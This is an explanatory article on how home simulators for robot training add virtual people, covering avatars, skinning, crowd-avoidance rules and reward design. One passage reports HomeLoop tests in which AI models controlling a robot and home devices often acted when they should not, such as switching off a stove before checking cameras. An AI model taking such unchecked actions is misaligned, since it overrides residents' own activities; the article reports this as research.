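# Simulated people and pets in the virtual homes where robots practise

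## Why robots practise in empty virtual homes

A home simulator is a computer program that models the inside of a house in enough detail for a virtual robot to move about and work there. Robotics researchers use these programs to train household robots and to test them before using real ones near families. The rooms usually have furniture, crockery and doors that open, but seldom people. A smaller group of researchers adds *simulated occupants*, which are virtual people or, much more rarely, animals, so that robots can practise around them.

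### Inside a home simulator

Stanford University's iGibson, described in *iGibson 1.0* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2020), is a typical example. It combines a physics engine, a renderer and a stock of ready-made models. The physics engine calculates how objects move when they are pushed or dropped. The renderer produces the images and depth readings that a robot's sensors would pick up from its position. The models are the robots, objects and rooms, including 15 homes with 108 rooms in total, which the team rebuilt from scans of real houses. Much of the simulation is approximate. For example, the team estimated an object's weight by searching Amazon and taking the median weight from the top 20 results.

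Some simulators skip the physics of an action. In AI2-THOR and VirtualHome, two others of the same period, a character near a closed cabinet selects "open" and the cabinet is open. Shen and colleagues accept this for studying plans, such as the order in which to do chores, but argue that it gets in the way of teaching a robot a task it will later have to do with a real arm.

### Learning by trial and error

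A trained robot acts according to its *policy*, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into actions. In most of the work described here, the policy is a neural network whose output is close to random before training. *Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error. The simulator supplies an observation, the policy picks an action, and the simulator computes the result and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. One run from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit is called an episode.

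Meta's simulator Habitat 3.0 offers a concrete case. Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, taught a virtual copy of Spot, the four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm on its back, to pick up objects. At each step the robot's reward was:

*2 on success + progress of the hand towards the object + progress of the arm back to its resting position − 0.005*

The first progress term applies until the robot has the object, and the second applies after that. If the robot drops the object or takes the wrong one, it loses 0.5 and the episode ends. The final 0.005 is a time penalty, which encourages the policy to finish quickly. The team ran 144 copies of the task at once on eight graphics processors. The policy reached a 90% success rate after about 100 million steps, which took roughly a day. An episode lasts at most 1,250 steps, so the robot made at least 80,000 attempts.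 A real Spot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need about eight weeks to make that many, and someone would have to put the object back each time.

Imitation learning is an alternative to reinforcement learning in which a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy it. Simulators can be used for this too. *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) added a virtual-reality interface that let people enter the simulated house and do the task with their own hands.

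Robots practise in software partly because it is faster. Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues (2026) add in *SceneSmith* that collecting data in real homes is costly and hard to spread across the variety of homes in which a robot may have to work, whereas a robot can fail safely in simulation. They cite 1X and Sunday, two companies that aim to put robots into arbitrary private houses, as examples of the demand. The case for simulation is stronger when people are involved, because a half-trained policy controlling a machine as heavy as a large dog is a hazard to anyone in the room. Real people also never behave the same way twice, which makes it hard to compare two robots fairly. In Habitat 3.0's evaluations, every competing policy starts from the same spot and meets the same virtual person walking the same route.

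Practice in simulation is of little use unless the skill carries over to a physical robot. How well it does so is called *sim-to-real transfer*. The standard way to improve it is to vary the simulation at random. iGibson can swap the materials in a room, change how its objects respond to force, or replace one table with another of a different shape, so that a policy does not come to depend on a single version of the kitchen. The policy may then handle a real kitchen as one more variation. Shen and colleagues report that policies trained in iGibson had worked on real robots. Newer systems do not always have that evidence. *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (Awomo-PhysicalRSI Team, 2026) showed that training data generated in one simulator raised a policy's success in a different simulator from 77% to 89%, which is encouraging, but it did not test the policy on a physical robot.

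### Better furnished, still unoccupied

Puig and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, with a few exceptions, the robots and other agents trained in virtual worlds were "largely hermits". They also complained that designers had assumed nothing in the house changes unless the robot changes it, even in simulators where the robot can pick things up and move them.

The homes have improved much since then. SceneSmith, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute, builds a house from a written description. Language models that can also interpret images propose, criticise and revise the design in five stages: the layout of the rooms, the furniture, things on the walls, things on the ceiling, and small objects that a robot could pick up. Pfaff and colleagues report an average of 71 objects per room, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier generators, and nearly 96% of the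 objects stay in place under simulated gravity. In a study, 205 participants judged SceneSmith's rooms more realistic than those of competing systems in 92% of comparisons.

None of SceneSmith's five stages adds a person, and its definition of a scene leaves people out too. A scene is a set of rooms, and a room is its walls, floor, doors and windows plus a list of objects. The sample descriptions include a nursery with a crib and a pet-grooming salon with a cage in the corner, but no baby or dog. The team also reports an error in which the cutlery on both sides of a dining table faces the same way, when it should face the diner on each side, although the scene contains no diners.

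Kairos-HomeWorld, which appeared in June 2026, also generates homes without people. *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the system can produce a whole home from one sentence of text. It comes from Ace Robotics, a start-up backed by the AI company SenseTime, with partners at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. *HomeWorld* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: a floor plan, furniture, a round of corrections, and small objects for the tabletops. The team trained the floor-plan stage on about 300,000 real residential plans and is releasing 5,000 furnished homes. The system estimates each small object's density and even stiffness, but not who owns it or when they might want it. The team compares its collection with eleven earlier ones on size, readiness for a simulator and number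 of movable objects, but not on residents. The Awomo system, from October 2026, also goes straight from rooms and objects to robot demonstrations.

Pfaff and colleagues conclude that generating environments is no longer the main bottleneck for training robots in simulation. Their figures support this for rooms and furniture, but the claim is premature for a home with somebody living in it, because neither SceneSmith nor HomeWorld produces one.

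Robots practise in empty virtual homes partly because people are hard to simulate. Bodies bend and deform as they move, and a robot trained with simulated people who all behave alike may cope badly with someone who behaves differently. Simulated people also slow the simulation down, which matters when training takes hundreds of millions of steps. On a single graphics processor, one copy of Habitat 3.0 ran at 245 frames per second with only a robot and at 136 with a robot and one virtual person.

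### What an empty home cannot teach

A robot that practises in an empty house never benefits from waiting, because a chair that blocks a doorway stays there unless the robot moves it. A reward like the one above also subtracts 0.005 for every step the robot spends standing still. The robot therefore learns not to wait, which is correct in an empty house. A person in a doorway will usually move within a few seconds, but the robot has had no chance to learn this. It has also had no chance to learn to give way, which can lose it more reward, because it has to reverse out of a corridor to let someone through and give up progress that its reward function rewards.

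How much distance a robot learns to keep from an obstacle depends on the penalty for hitting it. When Puig and colleagues trained their robot to travel to an object, each collision with the house or its furniture reduced its reward by 0.005, half the penalty for each step that passed. In a separate task, where the robot shares chores with a virtual person, hitting the person carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode. Success earns 10 in both tasks, so the two collision penalties are on roughly the same scale, and the one for hitting a person is a thousand times the one for hitting furniture. A robot that has trained only around furniture has no reason to treat a person differently from a sofa, or to slow down at a blind corner.

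A robot that practises in an empty home can also learn to trust its memory too much. If nobody else moves anything, a mug stays where the robot last saw it, so assuming it is still there never causes a mistake. In a real home, a resident might put the mug in the dishwasher. Residents may also start a job the robot was about to do, in which case the robot should do something else.

Some decisions arise only when somebody might be at home. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on household emergencies with simulated residents and visitors, giving each model control of a robot and the home's networked devices. In these tests, a smoke alarm may mean a pan on fire, a faulty sensor, or a resident frying dinner. Failed episodes in which a model did something it should have left alone outnumbered those in which it missed a necessary step by more than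 two to one. Several models turned off the stove before looking at any camera images. A test without residents would largely miss this fault, because turning off the stove in an empty home doesn't interrupt anyone's cooking. However, the models had not learned this behaviour in empty virtual homes, so the result does not show that such homes cause it.

### Body, movement and daily plan

A simulated occupant has three layers, and existing platforms supply them very unevenly.

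The *body* is what the robot can sense and collide with. A simulated person's body is called an *avatar*, and in Habitat 3.0 it is a jointed skeleton under a skin that bends with it. *Movement* is how the body moves around or reaches for a cup, including whether it walks or glides, how fast it goes, and whether it swerves when a robot rolls into its path. The *daily plan* determines where the occupant goes and why, such as going to the kitchen at seven to make coffee, then leaving the cup by the sofa. The program that controls both movement and the daily plan is the occupant's *behaviour model*.

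A robot can learn different things from each layer. A motionless mannequin is enough for it to learn to recognise a person and keep clear of one. The simulated person must move for the robot to learn to give way, and must follow a daily plan for it to learn that the cup by the sofa is likely to be there again tomorrow, or that seven in the morning is a bad time to mop the kitchen.

Simulated occupants also differ in whether they react to the robot, mostly in how they move. A *reactive occupant* changes its movement in response to the robot. The table compares five platforms that include simulated people.

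| Platform | Are the people animated? | Do they react to the robot? | Is there a robot? | Homes or scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome (2018; social version 2021) | Yes | No robot to react to | No | 7 in a 2020 count; 50 for the social version in a 2023 count |
| iGibson 2.0 (2021) | No, rigid figures on set tracks | No | Yes | 15 in the 2020 version; 50 in a 2023 count |
| SEAN 2.0 (2022) | Yes, on commands such as "walk" | Not recorded in the 2023 comparison | Yes | 3 |
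| Habitat 3.0 (2023) | Yes | Not in its walking task, where the route is scripted | Yes | About 200, of which the experiments used 59 |
| Isaac Sim, as used in HomeLoop (2026) | Yes, ten character models | Activities are scripted; the robot replans around people | Yes, five types | 2,100 home layouts |

The 2023 figures and the description of iGibson's people as rigid figures on rails come from Puig and colleagues, who were comparing rival platforms with their own. The lower counts for VirtualHome and iGibson come from Shen and colleagues. The counts probably differ because the two groups looked at different versions and defined a scene differently, so the column is only a guide to orders of magnitude.

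SEAN comes from a separate tradition, the study of how robots should move among pedestrians, which explains its three scenes. Tsoi, Hussein and colleagues (2020), in *SEAN*, demonstrated the first version with two robots in two environments, and it already had moving pedestrians. Tsoi, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAN 2.0*, point to earlier extensions of the robot simulator MORSE in which people responded to the robot, though the images were cruder than those of a modern game engine.

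NVIDIA's Isaac Sim has by far the most homes in the table because of HomeLoop, whose layouts come from a dataset of real Swiss apartments. All 2,100 homes use the same ten character models for residents, couriers and burglars. Each character follows an activity such as cooking, sleeping or collapsing, and the robot looks for another route if a character blocks its way.

VirtualHome's characters carry out whole household activities step by step, so it offers more of a daily plan than iGibson or SEAN, but it has no robot. Habitat 3.0 puts a robot and a moving, jointed person in the same home and lets them work on the same chores. In its walking task, though, the person has no plan and walks to one randomly chosen point after another.

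## How a simulated person's body is built and animated

A Habitat 3.0 avatar has a skeleton of rigid bones and a skin made of small flat faces whose corners are called vertices. The simulator uses the skeleton to set the avatar's pose and detect collisions, and uses the skin only to draw the avatar. A robot's camera therefore captures a rounded arm, but the robot collides with the simpler skeleton underneath. Puig and colleagues chose this design for speed, since testing a few dozen rigid pieces for contact is much faster than testing thousands of soft ones.

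### A body in 119 numbers

The skeleton and skin come from SMPL-X, a mathematical model of the human body that Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues introduced in *Expressive Body Capture* (2019). They fitted it to 5,586 3D scans of people. The model has 10,475 vertices and 54 joints, and 119 numbers determine the position of every vertex.

Ten of these numbers, the shape vector, describe the person's build. To define them, the team took 3,800 scans of people standing in the same pose and worked out the main ways bodies differ from the average. Each difference is a pattern of small displacements, one for every vertex, and the matching number sets how much of the pattern to add. The numbers have no everyday names such as height or waist size, but choosing them at random still gives a plausible body, so Habitat can create new people easily.

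The other 109 numbers are the pose vector. Of these, 75 are angles, three each for the body as a whole, the 21 body joints, the jaw and the two eyes. The 30 finger joints would need 90 more, but the model compresses these to 24. The last ten numbers control facial expression.

### How the skin follows the bones

When a joint turns, the simulator has to work out where the skin goes. Habitat uses linear blend skinning, which *SkinCells* (2025) calls the de facto standard in real-time applications. Every vertex has a weight for each bone that influences it. The weights are positive and add up to one. In a simplified form of the notation in *NiLBS* (2020), the formula is:

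*v′ = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ) v*

Here *v* is the vertex's position when the body is at rest and *v′* is its new position. *B₁* is the movement that carries the first bone from its resting position to its current one, and *w₁* is the vertex's weight for that bone. The formula calculates where the vertex would move if it were attached to each bone alone, then takes the weighted average of those positions.

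A simple example is a straight arm pointing to the right, with two bones, an upper arm and a forearm. A vertex halfway down the forearm has a weight of 1 for the forearm, so it moves with that bone. Another vertex, 4 cm below the elbow joint, has a weight of 0.5 for each bone. If the joint is at (0, 0), this vertex starts at (0, −4). The forearm then bends upwards by 90 degrees while the upper arm stays still. The vertex would stay at (0, −4) if it followed only the upper arm, and would move to (4, 0) if it followed only the forearm. Because the weights are equal, it moves to the average of these positions, (2, −2). That is only 2.8 cm from the joint, so the elbow has become about 30% thinner at that point.

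Twisting causes worse distortion. If the forearm twists by 180 degrees, a vertex with equal weights ends up in the centre of the arm, and the limb pinches shut like a sweet wrapper. This happens because, as *MoDA* (2023) explains, a weighted average of rotations is not necessarily a rotation, so it can shrink whatever it moves.

SMPL-X compensates by adjusting the skin before the bones move it. Nine numbers describe each joint's rotation, or 486 for the whole body, and each number has its own pattern of corrections for all 10,475 vertices. Pavlakos and colleagues learned these patterns from 1,786 scans of people in varied poses. Applying them in full takes about 15 million multiplications for each new pose, and Habitat does not use them.

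### Twelve bodies and one walk

Puig and colleagues calculated twelve bodies in advance (four male, four female and four neutral) rather than a new one for each episode. Habitat stores each body's skeleton and skin with the corrections frozen, so it only has to apply the skinning formula while the simulation runs. As a result, the avatars lose pose-dependent skin deformation, and their skin pinches at the elbows.

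This pinching hardly matters for a robot that keeps its distance from people. The depth camera on the simulated Spot's arm has a resolution of 224 by 171 and a 55-degree field of view, so at two metres one pixel covers roughly a centimetre, about the size of the 1.2 cm pinch in the elbow example. The pinch would matter more for a robot that had to pull a sleeve over that elbow.

The walk comes from AMASS, a collection of motion-capture recordings. In motion capture, cameras track small markers on a performer's body. Laboratories place the markers differently and use from 37 to 91 of them, so their recordings are hard to combine. In *AMASS*, Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) converted them all to SMPL, the predecessor of SMPL-X. Their software first takes 12 random frames of a performer and searches for the single body shape and the marker positions on it that best fit what the cameras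 recorded. It then keeps that shape fixed and finds the pose in every frame. The team merged 15 datasets, giving 42 hours of movement by 346 people.

Habitat's avatars walk using one clip from this collection, cut down to a single cycle in which each foot moves once. The simulator repeats the cycle until the avatar reaches the next point on its route. All twelve bodies therefore have the same gait, and a robot that trains with them never encounters a limp or a shuffle. To turn, the avatar rotates on the spot without any animation and then sets off. Puig and colleagues acknowledge that this looks wrong.

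Reaching for a cup is harder to animate, because a hand can reach the same place with the body in many different positions, some of them impossible for a real person. Habitat uses VPoser, a neural network that Pavlakos and colleagues trained on about a million recorded poses. VPoser compresses a body pose into 32 numbers, and typical values of those numbers correspond to natural poses. Running the network during the simulation would be slow, so Puig and colleagues ran it beforehand. For each body, they chose a set of points around the person and found a natural pose for reaching each one without moving the feet. During the simulation, Habitat moves the hand in a straight line to the cup by blending the nearest stored poses at each point along the line.

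This produces smooth movement within the range of the stored poses. It fails when the cup is too close to the body or too far away, where a real person would lean back or take a step.

When the hand reaches the cup, the simulator attaches the cup to it, then detaches the cup at the destination. The hand doesn't have to grip the cup, which can't slip and has no weight. Grasping is simplified for the robot too, since an object within 15 cm of its gripper jumps into place.

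### What an avatar costs in speed

Puig and colleagues measured the simulator's speed on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, in a small home of 69 square metres with two loose objects. The robots and avatars took random actions, and the simulator drew one depth image for each robot and avatar.

| Contents of each home | Homes running at once | Total frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1 | 245 |
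| One avatar | 1 | 188 |
| Two robots | 1 | 150 |
| One robot and one avatar | 1 | 136 |
| Two robots | 16 | 1,345 |
| One robot and one avatar | 16 | 1,191 |

The figure for a lone avatar is uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists it as 155 with a wide margin of error. The last two rows matter more for training, which runs many homes at once. In those rows, replacing a second robot with a person reduces speed by only about 11%, so most of the slowdown comes from adding any second moving body. Puig and colleagues attribute the rest to the avatar having more joints.

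Removing the skin made no noticeable difference to speed, and the team concluded that realistic looks barely slow the simulation. That is true of the simplified skin they tested, but they did not measure the speed with SMPL-X's pose corrections switched on. Training is also slower than the speeds in the table, because the robot's policy has to run and learn as well. When the team trained a robot to follow a person, 200 million steps took about four days on four newer processors, or roughly 580 steps per second in total.

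Habitat's developers describe it as ten times faster than earlier simulators with people in them. Their comparison supports this for VirtualHome, which ran at 10 steps per second, but not for iGibson, which reached 100 with stiff figures on tracks. Different teams measured these speeds on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

### Newer bodies and movements

Researchers have since improved the avatars' looks and their range of movement, mostly by calculating even more in advance.

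*Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the skin with a cloud of soft coloured blobs called Gaussians, which reproduce hair and clothing folds far better than a painted surface. The blobs follow an SMPL-X skeleton through the same skinning formula. A neural network could recalculate them for every pose, but the team exports them once and leaves the network out of the simulation, much as Habitat 3.0 does with its frozen skin. The blobs have no surface to bump into, so the simulator surrounds the bones with invisible capsules that the robot cannot enter.

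A motion-generation model called GAMMA produces the avatars' steps along routes through the particular home, rather than having them all repeat one walking loop. It generates this motion before the simulation starts, so the avatars cannot respond to a robot. The realism also slows the simulation, with each avatar adding about three milliseconds per frame. On an RTX 4090 graphics processor, a medium-sized scene ran at 94 frames per second when empty, 75 with one avatar and 58 with two. The collection has only six people, and the team kept back three of them for testing.

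Other researchers have expanded the existing avatars' range of movements. Habitat's bodies use the SMPL-X format, so they can play back any recorded or generated movement in that format. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds whole-body clips from AMASS and from Motion-X, a collection that includes finger and facial movements. Its simulated people can sit on a sofa or brush their teeth at a mirror, whereas Puig and colleagues had warned that their own method might not suit sitting down or opening a cabinet. A clip of someone sitting down fits only a seat of about the right height.

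The old shortcuts are still in use three years after Habitat 3.0. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has 37 tasks in which a robot arm works at a table beside a person. The human avatars are skinned skeletons that play clips from AMASS and from Mixamo, a library of movements by professional actors. Objects attach to the avatar's hand at a chosen frame. When the avatar opens a drawer, the simulator slides the drawer out in time with the animation, but the robot has to move things by physical force. Zhou and colleagues accept this difference because it makes each test repeatable, though they say that scripted clips do not capture the full variety of human behaviour.

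### Who is missing

Habitat's twelve people are all adults, because SMPL-X learned its range of shapes from adults. The scans behind that range come from a survey called CAESAR, which measured fewer than 5,000 people aged 18 to 65 in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy in the early 2000s. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (Brégier, Fiche and colleagues, 2025) found that bodies drawn at random from SMPL-X's neutral version are 172 cm tall on average. Worldwide, the average height at age 19 is about 159 cm for women and 171 cm for men. A robot trained only with such avatars gets no practice around toddlers or people over 65.

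One remedy is to blend an infant's body shape into the adult one. *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization* (2025) uses the SMPL-A model, which mixes an adult template with a child template in any proportion. The model then adds variations in build, but these are still adult ones.

Brégier and colleagues built Anny, a free body model that covers infants to elderly people. It draws on 1,136 body variations that artists made for the character-design program MakeHuman, rather than on scans. The user sets age, height, weight and other traits directly. The team adjusted the mix of bodies to match growth statistics from the World Health Organization. On three commercial scans of children, Anny's average error was 2.0 mm, compared with 3.2 mm for SMPL-X. This is a very small test, but the team knew of no public collection of child scans. They also warn that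 the traits reflect the artists' stereotypes of age and sex.

Getting such a body into a home simulator looks feasible. Anny's surface converts to SMPL-X's layout and back with an average error of 1.3 mm, and *SOMA* (2026) offers a common framework that accepts Anny and four other body models. Movement is the larger gap, since a toddler's body playing Habitat's walking clip would look like a small adult walking.

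Habitat's standard avatars walk and reach, but they don't use wheelchairs or walking frames. Simulating people who do takes more than changing the avatar's body shape. A simulated wheelchair user needs a chair that moves with the body and takes up space in a doorway, and arms that push the wheels. The stored reaching poses would also be wrong, because they assume someone standing with both feet in place. A walking frame raises similar problems because it is a separate object that the person leans on, lifts and sometimes leaves in the hall.

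Crawling and falling are easier in that they need no equipment, and a suitable recording could drive the same skeleton. HomeLoop's characters can already collapse on cue. But a clip of a fall looks the same whether the person lands on a carpet or across the arm of a chair, unless the simulator also calculates the forces. Rehabilitation research may supply the missing movements for altered walking. *Wearable-informed generative digital avatars predict task-conditioned post-stroke locomotion* (2025) concerns avatars that reproduce how people walk after a stroke.

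## How simulated people walk and react to a robot

An avatar with a skeleton and a walking animation still needs rules for where it goes and what it does when a robot is in the way. Most of these rules come from research on crowds. They treat each person as a point or disc moving across a floor plan, with a position and a velocity, and the simulator draws the walking body at that position. Some rules leave the robot out entirely, while others make people step aside before it gets near them.

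### People who ignore the robot

The simplest rule is in Habitat 3.0's walking task, where the avatar takes the shortest route from one random point to the next. It never changes course for the robot, and a collision ends the episode, so the robot alone has to avoid collisions. Puig and colleagues found that the robot learned to back up and make way in narrow spaces. The avatar's top speed is the same as the robot's, 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), which is a jogging pace.

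Recorded people ignore the robot too, but they move more naturally. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from 44 videos that people filmed while walking through 29 cities. They cut the videos into 20-second clips, then used existing vision models to estimate distances in each frame, mark walkable ground and track the pedestrians. Each clip becomes a map on which every tracked pedestrian is a moving disc with a radius of 0.25 m. During training, the discs repeat the pedestrians' recorded movements, while the robot starts near the person who held the camera and moves according to its policy. The simulator draws no images, so it runs at about 1,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. The training set has 6,075 clips, or nearly 34 hours of walking.

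The method has limits for household robots. The videos show city streets, so they don't capture household movements such as carrying laundry through a doorway. A pedestrian who stepped aside for the camera does the same in the replay, even if the robot is somewhere else. The recovered positions are also rough. When Wang and colleagues replayed the camera's own path in place of the robot's, the simulator recorded a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes, although the people filming presumably did not collide with pedestrians that often.

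### ORCA, in which each party does half

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, is the most common way to make simulated people avoid one another precisely. It treats each person or robot as a disc and computes a new velocity for it many times a second.

Take a person A and a robot B, with positions *p*, velocities *v* and radii *r*. ORCA starts by finding every velocity of A relative to B that would make them touch within the next *τ* seconds. This set is the velocity obstacle:

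*VO = { w : |t·w − (p_B − p_A)| < r_A + r_B for some time t between 0 and τ }*

If the current relative velocity, *v_A − v_B*, is inside this set, they are on course to collide. ORCA then finds *u*, the smallest change that would bring the relative velocity to the edge of the set. It gives half of that change to each party, so A may choose any velocity *v* for which:

*(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0*

Here *n* is the direction pointing out of the velocity obstacle at the nearest point on its edge. A straight line divides the velocities A could have, and the condition rules out those on one side. A then takes the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one. Each additional person nearby adds another line.

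For example, a person and a robot are 4 m apart and approaching each other head-on, each at 1 m/s. The person's disc has a radius of 0.30 m and the robot's 0.25 m, so they would touch when their centres are 0.55 m apart, after about 1.7 seconds. Their relative speed is 2 m/s, and the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids contact is 2 × 0.55 ÷ 4, or about 0.28 m/s. Each makes half of that change, 0.14 m/s, almost entirely sideways. After two seconds, each has moved about 0.27 m to the side, and they pass with almost no gap.

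This works well when both follow the rule. If the person keeps walking straight, the robot's half of the change is not enough. At each later update the robot makes half of the change still needed, so it gets out of the way, but later than it should.

### Two sets of homes with ORCA

The radii in that example come from Social-HM3D, a collection of 844 scanned buildings with people added. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2024) built it on Habitat 3.0 for *From Cognition to Precognition* because they found the people in earlier collections unconvincing. Some wandered at random or repeated the same movements, and others had no walking animation.

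Each person in Social-HM3D has two goals within the area the robot has to cross, which makes encounters more likely. People alternate between walking and resting, and stop for good once they have finished. Their speeds vary at random between 0.8 and 1.2 times the robot's. According to *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), spaces of up to 40 m² have at most two people, those of 40 to 80 m² have four, and larger ones have six. Four people would be a lot for a 45 m² flat, but the collection also includes shops and offices. Social-HM3D has become a common test, and sixteen teams competed on it in a robotics challenge in 2025.

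Gong and colleagues write that the simulated people use ORCA to avoid "each other", which leaves it unclear whether they also avoid the robot. One result suggests that they do little to avoid it. A robot that also used ORCA, and knew everyone's exact position and speed, still hit someone in nearly half of its episodes. Cramped rooms may explain some of these collisions, but there should have been far fewer if the people had been doing their half of the avoiding.

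*Robots Ask the Way* (Sacco, Scofano and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Habitat 3.0c, which extends Habitat 3.0 to homes with several residents. The robot can ask them for directions to the person it is looking for. The residents use ORCA to avoid collisions, but with a probability of 0.25 they ignore the robot for a whole episode. This is meant to make people sometimes walk into the robot, so that it learns to yield.

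They give no source for the figure of 0.25 and do not say whether the simulator draws once for the whole household or once for each person. With three residents, separate draws would raise the chance that at least one of them ignores the robot from 25% to 58% (1 − 0.75³). In either case, the robot can detect that someone is ignoring it only when that person fails to move.

### Social forces

The social force model is older than ORCA and more widely used. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier simulators for robots among people. Four of them, including SEAN 2.0, offer social forces, and three offer ORCA.

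Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), describe a pedestrian as if forces were pushing and pulling on them. The forces are not physical. They stand for the person's motives, such as wanting to get somewhere or feeling uncomfortable near a stranger, and their sum gives the person's acceleration:

*acceleration = (v⁰e − v)/τ + pushes from other people + pushes from walls + attractions*

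The first term brings people back to their desired speed, *v⁰*. Here *e* is the direction of the goal, *v* the current velocity, and *τ* the adjustment time, which Helbing and Molnár set at 0.5 seconds. They drew desired speeds from a bell curve with an average of 1.34 m/s, about half of Habitat 3.0's speed limit.

The push from another person is the slope of an invisible hill around them, whose height is:

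*V(b) = 2.1 e^(−b/0.3)*, where *2b = √((|r| + |r − s|)² − |s|²)*

In this formula, *r* is the line from the other person to the walker, and *s* is the stretch the other person will cover in the next two seconds. The hill is therefore an oval that extends in front of anyone who is moving. For someone walking at 1.34 m/s, it reaches about 2.7 m ahead, so people start to move out of the way before that person arrives. Walls have taller but narrower hills. Anything outside a walker's 200-degree field of view has half the effect.

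For someone standing still, *b* is the distance *d* between the two people, and the push is *7 e^(−d/0.3)* m/s², or 0.25 m/s² at one metre and 1.3 m/s² at half a metre. The urge to start walking from a standstill is 1.34 ÷ 0.5, or 2.7 m/s², which is stronger than either push. With these settings, a person heading straight for a stationary robot would stop only when their centres were 0.29 m apart, but a person and robot of Social-HM3D's sizes touch at 0.55 m. Helbing and Molnár knew that their pedestrians had no solid core, and accepted this because the walkers in their simulations always kept far enough apart. A simulator that uses the model around robots needs different settings or solid bodies.

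Xia and colleagues consider both ORCA and social forces too crude to capture the variety of real movement, so their simulator uses a learned model instead. The model takes a person's recent path, the paths of people nearby and a map, and generates the next five seconds of walking. A separate neural network then moves the 24 joints of a physically simulated body along that path, so the person can stumble and fall. In eight scenes with 3 to 15 people each, 89% of walkers succeeded with the learned paths, compared with 74% when the same bodies followed social-force paths. Collisions between people fell from 17% to 8%. These figures measure how well simulated people get around without falling or bumping into things, not how closely they resemble real pedestrians or how they treat a robot.

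### A doorway and a corridor

The rules differ most in tight spaces, which are common in homes. A person with a radius of 0.30 m and a robot with a radius of 0.25 m need 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 m to pass side by side. A doorway 0.90 m wide is too narrow for this, so one of them has to wait.

When a robot and a person meet head-on in the middle of a corridor wide enough for both, how far the robot has to sidestep depends on the person. Their centres must be at least 0.55 m apart for them to pass. If both sidestep equally, each moves 0.275 m, but if the person doesn't sidestep, the robot has to move the full 0.55 m.

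| Passage | The person does half | The person keeps to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway, 0.90 m | One of them waits | The robot waits or backs out |
| Corridor, 1.20 m | Each sidesteps 0.275 m | The robot cannot get past |
| Corridor, 1.60 m | Each sidesteps 0.275 m | The robot sidesteps 0.55 m |

In the 1.20 m corridor, a person in the middle leaves only 0.30 m on each side, too little for the 0.50 m wide robot. The robot has to reverse all the way out, although a small step aside by the person would have let it through. In corridors from 1.15 m to just under 1.60 m wide, the robot can get past a simulated person in the middle only if that person moves aside.

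Neither ORCA nor the social force model has a rule for who goes first. ORCA only chooses velocities for the next few seconds. When two agents meet in a doorway, the frame prevents them from moving sideways, and they may slow to a stop, facing each other. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack "higher-level human behaviors like yielding".

Something like taking turns can still emerge from social forces. Helbing and Molnár simulated two groups trying to go through a narrow door in opposite directions. Once one person got through, others going the same way followed easily. The pressure of the waiting group eventually stopped them, and the flow reversed. This happened several times, as it does at real doors, without any of the simulated people planning it. But the switch depends on a crowd building up, so this mechanism doesn't apply when one resident meets one robot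 in a kitchen doorway.

### Pushing through and holding back

Whether a robot learns to wait for people depends on how often they yield to it in training. Habitat 3.0's chore-sharing task deducts 5 points for hitting a person and 0.005 for each step. Suppose the robot meets someone at a doorway and can either wait 100 steps or keep going and rely on the person to stop. It loses 0.5 points by waiting and 5*q* on average by going ahead, where *q* is the chance that the person does not stop. Waiting is better only if *q* is above 10%. The threshold falls to about 3% if the robot also loses the 10 points it would have earned for finishing when it hits someone.

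If simulated people always yield, *q* is zero and waiting is never the better choice, so the robot learns to push through and rely on real people to get out of its way. If they never yield, *q* is one and the robot learns to give way every time. It may then reverse out of a corridor for someone who has already stepped aside, or wait at a door for a person who is waiting to let it through. The 25% in Habitat 3.0c is well above the threshold in this example, so waiting would be the better choice there too, even though most residents give way.

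Wang and colleagues produced the best evidence of the first problem. They trained three versions of their robot on the same streets, each with a different kind of simulated pedestrian. The first kind repeated recorded movements. The second tried to follow recorded paths but used social forces to avoid the robot and one another. The third was controlled by Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how pedestrians will move and takes the robot into account. The team then tested each robot with all three kinds of pedestrian, and again in Arena, a separate simulator whose crowds use social forces. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot hit a pedestrian.

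| People in training | Tested with recorded people | Tested with social-force people | Tested with Trajectron++ people | Tested in Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, never react | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% |
| Social force | 21.1% | 7.6% | 21.8% | 39.4% |
| Trajectron++ | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 20.0% |

The robot trained with social-force people collided 7.6% of the time when people moved out of its way as they had in training, and 21.1% of the time when they did not react. This would be expected if the robot had learned to rely on people to avoid it. It also spent more than twice as long within 1.2 m of people as the robot trained with recorded people.

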